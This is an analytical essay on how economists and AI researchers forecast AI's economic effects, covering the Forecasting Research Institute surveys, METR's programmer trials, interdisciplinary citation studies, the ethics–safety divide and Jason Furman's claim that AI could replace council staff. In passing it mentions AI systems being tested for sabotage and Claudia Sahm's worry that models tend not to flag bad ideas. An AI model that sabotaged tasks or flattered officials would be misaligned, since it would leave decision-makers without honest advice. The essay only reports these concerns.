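| UK AI Economics Institute | What companies volunteer, LinkedIn data and possibly tax records | "Selected analysis" | The institute, guided by government priorities | Ministers, while companies can withhold data |
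| International panels | Mainly published research | Publish their own assessments | The panel, within the task governments set | The governments that set it up |
| University economists without an agreement | Public data | Free | The researchers and their funders | The university or funder |

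## Forecasts compared: where economists and AI researchers disagree

AI companies and governments hire economists partly because they believe economists know something about AI's effects that engineers do not. But in May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he broadly expected AGI around 2030, and added, "My economist friends, I feel, are still not taking this seriously enough" (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)).

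Hassabis could mean that economists doubt AI will become so capable, or that they accept it will but still expect the economy to change slowly. Researchers can find out which view economists hold by asking them and AI specialists the same questions, and can later check some of the answers against what happened.

### The same questions for both groups

The largest comparison on economic effects is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and only 3% of the invited experts finished. Just two of the economists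 came from the group the researchers had classed as well known.

The participants first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

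They then forecast the economy, overall and under each scenario. The table gives the median answers, with company staff and policy researchers combined as AI specialists. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Median forecast for the US | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
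|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth to 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

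Economists and AI specialists gave the same overall growth forecast for 2030, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect slower growth in the late 2040s than the average of about 4% that the United States had between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast comes near the 30% a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested for the end of this decade. O'Neill and colleagues use his figure in one of their scenarios.

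The employment forecasts are gloomier. Economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall to 55%, a difference of 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at today's population. Yet they put unemployment at only 6% in the rapid scenario, because official statistics do not count people who have stopped looking for work as unemployed. Checking these forecasts against the unemployment rate alone could therefore miss most of the effect.

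### Capabilities or consequences

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts. For growth to 2030, about 84% of the variation is individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers. Nearly all the rest is disagreement between economists about how much growth would follow in a given scenario (16.1%), rather than about which scenario is likely (0.3%).

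This result depends on how much the economists think rapid progress would raise growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If one economist at 6.7% and another at 20% both expected growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.4% otherwise, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.12 percentage points. If both instead expected growth of 15% in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would differ by about 1.7 points, although they would disagree just as much about the technology. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI, and Karger and colleagues could be right about economists who don't.

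The survey has other weaknesses. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people who agreed that it was likely may have pictured quite different AI systems. Karger and colleagues would then have counted a disagreement about technology as one about economics. Based on participants' written reasons, they think this happened only to a small extent. They also suspect that participants stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

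The comparison between professions supports the same conclusion as the split among economists. These economists were no more sceptical about the technology than the AI specialists were, but they expected less economic growth from it. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7% and 20%, and the middle half of the AI specialists between about 5% and 20%. At the specialists' 5.3% annual growth, the economy doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at the economists' 3.5%.

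This partly supports Hassabis, though he would probably find the AI specialists too cautious as well, since most of them thought rapid progress by 2030 unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys, and says the panel's members include 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. Early results showed only small differences between the professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. The company heads may know more than the panel because they see unreleased models, or they may be exaggerating, and it won't be clear which until the outcomes are known.

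The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its panel saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Critics of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had asked people to predict what share of the panel would judge progress to be "rapid" when the time came. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" also expects most of the panel to choose something else. The institute revised its report.

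### METR's trial with programmers

In 2025 METR asked economists and machine learning experts to forecast the result of a randomized trial of how AI affects programming speed. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software they knew well, and collected 246 tasks they already planned to do. It decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, the machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%.

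In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the experts had expected about 61. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the forecasts were clearly wrong for these programmers and tools. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR (2026) no longer treats it as a guide to current ones. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, programmers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code. The returning programmers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower), but both intervals include zero.

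Both figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

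Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. All the work takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the long task, the trial measures no saving.

METR concluded that its study design had stopped working. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that recent models speed programmers up materially, while the full update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. METR considered giving everyone the same task, as it later did to compare Claude Fable 5 with an older model. This method prevents participants from choosing which tasks to submit, but it measures their performance on work that someone else picked.

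So the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% may describe 2026 better than early 2025. An error of about a year matters much more to a firm that has just cut its hiring than to someone planning for 2040. The trial also gives no reason to prefer one profession's forecasts, since economists and machine learning experts made almost the same mistake.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to predict a range of risks and developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both underestimated AI progress. For example, models did better than either group expected on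 tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The results suggest that knowing a subject well gives little advantage in forecasting it, although the tournament did not compare economists with AI researchers.

The LEAP panel later made the same mistake. In November and December 2025, its experts predicted the best score on a set of 15 hard programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while earlier models had solved one each and three different ones between them. The forecast was much too low, by what looks like five years, but a gain of a few problems is a small basis for judging the panel.

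In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows that superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

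AI researchers have had to revise their longer forecasts as well. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The median expert on the LEAP panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, expects it in 2050. But the panel was forecasting when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company has built it. Since AI specialists have repeatedly underestimated progress over one or two years, dates like 2050 may also be too late. Those dates could still be right if the remaining abilities are much harder to build than those that existing tests measure.

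Economists have made fewer forecasts that can be scored. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago has asked leading American economists whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over ten years. Most agreed that it would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. An answer like "uncertain" can't be scored, and a prediction that productivity will rise is easy to get right.

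Forecasts about jobs have more often been too dramatic. Examples include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the warnings about offshoring, although warning that a job is vulnerable is a weaker claim than predicting that it will disappear. These cases and METR's first trial suggest that people from both fields underestimate how fast AI's test scores will rise and expect a technical ability to change actual work sooner than it does.

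### How fast the effects will arrive

The main positions do not divide by profession. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.07% a year, which is cautious even for an economist. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, about 0.2 percentage points faster than before. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put AI's contribution at between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs.

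*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecasts an even larger productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's figure. It uses a formula similar to Acemoglu's and draws on an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by 8%. Unlike Acemoglu, the paper assumes that firms automate every exposed task, and it replaces his labour saving of 27% with a productivity gain of 175%. This replacement is questionable because people who become 175% more productive need 64% less time, and a saving of 64% would give a total gain of about 7%. That is still 11 times Acemoglu's result, and most of the remaining gap depends on how many tasks firms automate.

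In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position close to that of many economists. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks will exaggerate how ready AI is for most jobs, because benchmarks need answers that somebody can check.

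Economists in the survey most often explained their modest growth forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. These comparisons deserve weight, but AI could spread faster because many workers can start using it on the computers they already have. Within about a year, the programmers in METR's second trial went from volunteering to work without AI to avoiding doing so. Reorganising a company around AI takes longer, and workers' enthusiasm does not show that companies will do it quickly.

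The economist Anton Korinek is closer to Hassabis. He thinks governments should prepare for several possible futures instead of waiting for experts to agree on one. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out the model behind Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. The extreme scenario, with 15% growth, assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The researchers also asked American adults what they expected, and the median answers fit the middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4%.

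The economists' own uncertainty is a good argument for this approach. Their combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that, in the rapid scenario, fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. The scenario itself has a 14% chance, so the chance of both is roughly 2%. A government that planned only for the median forecast would be unprepared for this outcome. But a scenario without a probability can't be wrong. If growth in 2030 is 3%, nobody can say how well Korinek and his co-authors forecast it, so their kind of work helps with planning but does almost nothing to build a track record.

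Some predictions of disaster are equally hard to check in advance. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he expects growth of 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so several years of ordinary growth would not count against his view.

### The next forecasts to check

Other predictions can be checked soon. Elon Musk said in September 2026 that AI could double US growth to 4% in 2027. Three days earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a median projection of 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). In December, economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley forecast growth of between 1.9% and 2.5%, according to *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

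Whichever forecast proves closer, the result will be weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The banks expect growth to slow mainly because spending on AI will rise less quickly. Building data centres adds to national output even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive. Growth of 4% could come from a construction boom, and a recession could follow if the boom ended. Macroeconomists polled for the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Productivity over several years would be a better test of whether AI is changing how people work.

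A public bet comes closer to testing forecasts of explosive growth. The bet is on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives the odds as four to one against, which implies a probability of 20%. A bet like this forces both sides to define what they mean, which a statement that something "could" happen does not. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, but he never said how likely this was, so his warning will be hard to score even in 2030.

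The record is too small to rank economists against AI researchers as forecasters. Even if two groups are equally skilled, one of them will win all of three independent contests a quarter of the time, and the only contest that clearly compared these two groups, METR's first trial, was a draw. The cases do suggest that forecasts go wrong in the steps between a model's test score and the work a firm gets done.

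Researchers could examine those steps separately. Before a company gives its staff a new model, economists and AI researchers could each predict the model's score on a test of the company's work, the share of staff who will use it after six months, the time it will save them on a typical task, and how much more the company will produce. After a few hundred predictions, it should be clear whether AI researchers are better at predicting test scores and economists at predicting output. If neither group is better at any of the four, companies and governments will need a reason other than accuracy to hire economists to forecast AI's effects.

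## How far outside disciplines have changed AI research

Even if economists forecast no better than engineers, they may be worth hiring because they change what AI researchers work on. But outsiders can attend meetings or be cited in papers without affecting that research.

Programmes, staff lists and author lists show who took part, and reference lists show whose work AI researchers cite, but not whether the citation mattered. Suppose 30 of 100 papers on reward functions cite contract theory, but 28 of them mention it in only one sentence of the introduction, and only two teams designed their experiments differently because of it. A citation count would include all 30. To show that contract theory changed the research, a reviewer would have to find those two teams and compare their work with that of similar teams who had never heard of the theory.

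### Who writes about AI and society

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, two political scientists and a computational linguist at the University of Zurich studied who takes part in AI research (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025). They analysed 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society. Researchers post their work on arXiv, often before a journal accepts it.

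The study identified each author's discipline from their earlier publications. An author with at least 90% of those publications in computer science and engineering counted as a computer scientist. The same threshold applied to natural science and medicine, and to the social sciences and humanities. Everyone else got two labels. To find societal content, research assistants marked about 1,000 sentences according to whether they mentioned an ethical value, such as fairness, or a public issue, such as misinformation. Software trained on these examples then classified the sentences in every paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. A language model also extracted each paper's main research question, and 12% of these questions concerned society.

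Teams with social scientists or humanists but no natural scientists wrote the most about society. On average, 20.9% of their sentences addressed it, compared with 7.8% for teams of only computer scientists. The gap of 13 percentage points shrinks to 5.6 points after accounting for year, subfield, team size and paper length. Over the decade, however, computer scientists working without outsiders came to write most of the societal content.

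| Type of team | Share of societal sentences, 2014 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanists, no natural scientists | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| With natural scientists or doctors | 25.3% | 25.0% |

Social scientists may also be on the teams in the last row, so their part in this research may have fallen less than the middle row suggests. In the paper's text, the share of interdisciplinary teams is stable at about 75%, but its chart shows computer-science-only teams in the majority every year. The chart must be right, because if computer-science-only teams produced only a quarter of the papers and wrote less about society than everyone else, they could not have written 71% of the societal sentences.

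Markus and colleagues suggest that conferences may have pushed computer scientists towards these subjects by asking for statements on social impact, or that researchers may have turned to applications once the basic methods worked. Some of the people counted as computer scientists may instead be social scientists who mostly publish computational work. If conferences were the cause, that would be a kind of success for outsiders, whose concerns would have spread so widely that computer scientists now take them up without their prompting.

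The figures don't measure whether work that raised societal concerns also drew on knowledge from other disciplines. The coding rules count even a brief mention of society, such as the use of political tweets as data. The computer-science-only total therefore includes both computer scientists who base a training method on contract theory and those who test a program on tweets about an election.

ArXiv is also a poor place to look for economists and lawyers. Economists mostly circulate working papers through bodies such as the NBER and then publish in economics journals, while American legal scholars write for law reviews. An article on taxing AI companies would enter the sample only if its author also posted it on arXiv under one of the four headings. Markus and colleagues chose arXiv because they wanted to study the people who build AI. But economists now have their own conferences and volumes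 on AI and may have less reason to join a computer science paper, so their share on arXiv could fall while their total output grows. Work inside companies is missing too. If Zoë Hitzig persuaded Anthropic to train a model differently, publication data would not show the change unless somebody published it.

### What AI researchers cite

Citations track the movement of ideas more closely. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers 573,126 citations among papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision between 2015 and 2024. Each community cited itself more than chance would predict and cited the other two less. Researchers who seldom read neighboring subfields are unlikely to read law reviews regularly.

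AI researchers cite some outside disciplines. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links 30% of machine learning's citations to statistical disciplines, while language processing is closer to linguistics and psychology. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,006 papers on language models from leading AI venues and found 2,544 psychology publications among their references. But citing a work doesn't always mean understanding it, as their subtitle, *How AI Research (Mis)Engages with Psychology*, implies.

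Other disciplines also draw heavily on computer science. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that research using AI cites computer science alone almost as often as research in general cites all outside fields combined. Economists who adopt AI methods will therefore read a good deal of computer science, even if computer scientists read no economics.

### Three borrowed ideas

Tracing individual ideas shows more clearly whether outsiders changed the research. An idea has been adopted, rather than merely cited, if people outside its home discipline use it to decide what to measure or build.

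Occupational task categories have spread furthest in AI research. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used the US Labor Department's descriptions of occupations to work out which kinds of task computers were taking over. Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, the Anthropic Economic Index and OpenAI's GDPval all sort work by occupation or task. The categories are graded "adopted" because AI companies use them to measure their own products. But the companies have adopted the categories more readily than the related economics, such as estimates of how demand responds to prices.

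The growth condition for an intelligence explosion goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 model. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied growth theory to AI in a 2018 paper, and Whitfill and Wu, followed by Cunningham and colleagues, tried to quantify the condition. Only forecasters of AI progress have adopted it, and they now use it to choose what to estimate. The company experiments that would test it best have been proposed but not run.

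The theory of incomplete contracts has had less effect. Oliver Hart and other economists developed it in the 1980s, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied it to AI alignment in 2018. The UK AI Security Institute has since included contract theory in general on its list of problems, with grants attached. But the specific proposals from 2018 are still only research or theory, so the grade is "cited". The grade would rise if a developer trained a system to anticipate a community's disapproval and compared it with one trained in the usual way.

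Of the three ideas, the one that came with a free database spread the most and the one that needs a new training method spread the least. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and all three are ideas that somebody in AI noticed. A fairer test would start with a list of proposals, such as the 64 questions from the 2023 law workshop, and find out what became of each one, including the many that were probably ignored.

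### Economists and everyone else

Some critics care more about which outsiders have influence than about how much they have. They complain that economists crowd out sociologists, historians, workers and people in poorer countries. In August 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh to add workers' perspectives to the Fed's task force on AI. Bracken (2026) reports in *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force* that three of the task force's members had "direct financial ties to the AI industry".

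Economists study workers constantly, using payroll records that cover millions of people, but those records cannot show which changes a clerk would have accepted or what mistakes the clerk saw the software make. Economists also use other disciplines. Stevenson's comparison between AI and housework is history, and Marinescu's explanation of why women's well-being fell is close to sociology. But an economist who borrows a historical case tends to choose one that fits the question already asked. A historian might ask a different question, such as how the owners of new machines won the political fights over them.

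Poorer countries have a stronger complaint. O'Neill and colleagues write that AI depends on insecure data work concentrated in the global South, while a few companies in the North capture the value. They also worry that systems trained on Western data will push aside other languages and cultures. Most of the employment evidence so far comes from American payrolls and surveys, which miss outsourced work. An American firm that automates customer service may first cut jobs in Manila. Researchers have reasons to study the US, since the data are better there and American firms adopted AI early, but those reasons don't justify leaving out outsourced workers. In autumn 2026, In Development and Asterisk made a small effort to fill the gap by announcing an essay contest on AI in low- and middle-income countries, with $10,000 in prize money according to EconoTimes.

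O'Neill and colleagues object to mainstream economics itself. They belong to the "post-growth" school, whose members want rich countries to aim for well-being within environmental limits instead of a larger economy. They argue that alignment is also an economic problem, because developers who build AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would be training it to pursue exponential growth. They propose replacing optimisation with "satisficing", which means aiming for enough instead of the maximum. They would also cap resource use, because efficiency alone may not reduce it. If AI halves the energy needed for each product and people then buy three times as many, energy use rises by 50%.

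The claim about training is the weak part of the argument. Developers train models to predict text, complete tasks and please users, and none of these is the same as raising national output. An economy that rewards growth does influence which products companies build and how quickly they release them. Many mainstream economists would accept that point, but it concerns companies' incentives rather than model training.

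Mainstream economics does not always recommend more output. Charles Jones used a standard model to argue for heavy spending on reducing existential risk. O'Neill and colleagues' claim about where economists put their effort is better supported, because Leam's complaint about the scenarios for 2030 backs it up.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Even researchers who agree that AI needs restraint often work separately. AI ethics draws on law and the social sciences, and is mainly about harms that are already happening, such as discrimination. AI safety is more technical and mainly about losing control of capable systems. Ethics researchers sometimes accuse safety researchers of distracting attention from people who are suffering now. Safety researchers reply that engineers can't work out what to change from a demand for "justice".

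Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways of handling this split. In "radical confrontation", the two camps try to discredit each other. In "disengagement", each avoids the argument and continues its technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", the camps work separately. If an AI system decides who receives welfare payments, one team might test it for discrimination and another for sabotage, without comparing results. In "critical bridging", which they favour, both camps work on a shared problem, such as explaining the system's decisions, while stating openly where they still disagree.

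A comparison of the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers shows that both fields worry about unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and that both try to teach AI systems human values. Their reasons differ. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold somebody accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or test it, are common in ethics research but almost absent from safety research.

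The language of AI safety papers has moved closer to that of AI ethics papers. This may reflect common interests, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools could be making everyone's prose more alike. Only one of them sorted the papers into categories, and another reader might have sorted some differently.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mix less than their subjects do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field. Five co-authorship links connect only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

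Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between AI ethics and AI safety research depends on very few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with ethics or safety. In addition, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The divide is real, but many researchers have at least some familiarity with both sides.

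The two camps will still disagree over money even when they share problems. A funder with one grant left may have to choose between studying biased welfare decisions now and preventing a catastrophe later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding and moral disagreements aside, and accept that compromise can weaken the rules both camps want. When it does, confrontation may be the better choice.

### Could AI do the experts' work?

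The newest challenge to all outside experts, including economists, is that AI may be able to do much of their work. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, from 2013 to 2017. In October 2026, he said that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of the council's staff, according to *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026). In an essay of 1 November, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did.

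Furman launched a website of economic data and analysis that he built in his spare time with Claude and a few research assistants. Irwin writes that such work used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Furman thinks AI analysis is more reliable than any human's if other AI agents check the facts, but less creative than the best people's. He also built a system that turned a short prompt into a 65-page paper in about six hours, and judged the result too weak for a mid-level journal.

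He applies the task-based model to his own career. As a junior member of the council in the 1990s, he tracked data and drafted memos, reports and speeches, and he thinks AI could do 95% of that work. As chair, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which AI could not do for him. He bases the distinction on tasks rather than seniority. He expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, to be safer than some experienced economists at his old one, because those junior staff run meetings and build coalitions. The estimate of ten people is his own judgement of an office he used to run, and no president has tried it.

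*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected replies from other veterans of economic policy who disagreed. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that a president wants to know how a jobs report fits the administration's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, and that AI is bad at reading a room. This supports keeping some people, but Furman already keeps ten. Casey Mulligan's experience that AI tools increased demand for economists challenges that number more directly. Anna Wong, an economist at Bloomberg, finds it empowering that senior people no longer depend on anyone, but fears that AI will supply the ideas if no young experts replace the old ones.

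Claudia Sahm, who once worked for Furman, shares that fear about training and also thinks he put the council's tasks ahead of its mission, the most important part of which is stopping bad ideas. 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese summary of her Bloomberg column, recounts her example of the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who often said the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo as a council staffer in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Presidents choose the council's leaders partly because they share the president's outlook. Many staff economists, by contrast, are on leave from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they have less to lose by saying no, and in Sahm's experience they say it more often.

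She also recalls President Obama asking why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans could not come up with $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff searched every data set they could find and wrote several memos. She argues that AI would have made the work faster but could not have produced a better answer, because nobody had one yet.

Sahm says that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas. That is probably too strong, since an official can ask a model to list the flaws in a plan, and any good model would produce objections to atomic bombs. But someone has to ask, and an official who dislikes the answer can reword the question until the answer is more favorable. Furman would have his remaining staff talk constantly with outside economists who challenge their ideas. This partly answers Sahm's objection, but outsiders rarely see a confidential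 plan in time to stop it.

Sahm accepts that AI could check the council's work and save its staff time. She regards the division of labour as a choice about job design, not a fact about AI's abilities. Her point about distance matters most when the subject is AI, because a council that used Claude to analyse a tax on computing power would be taking advice from the product of a company that might have to pay the tax.
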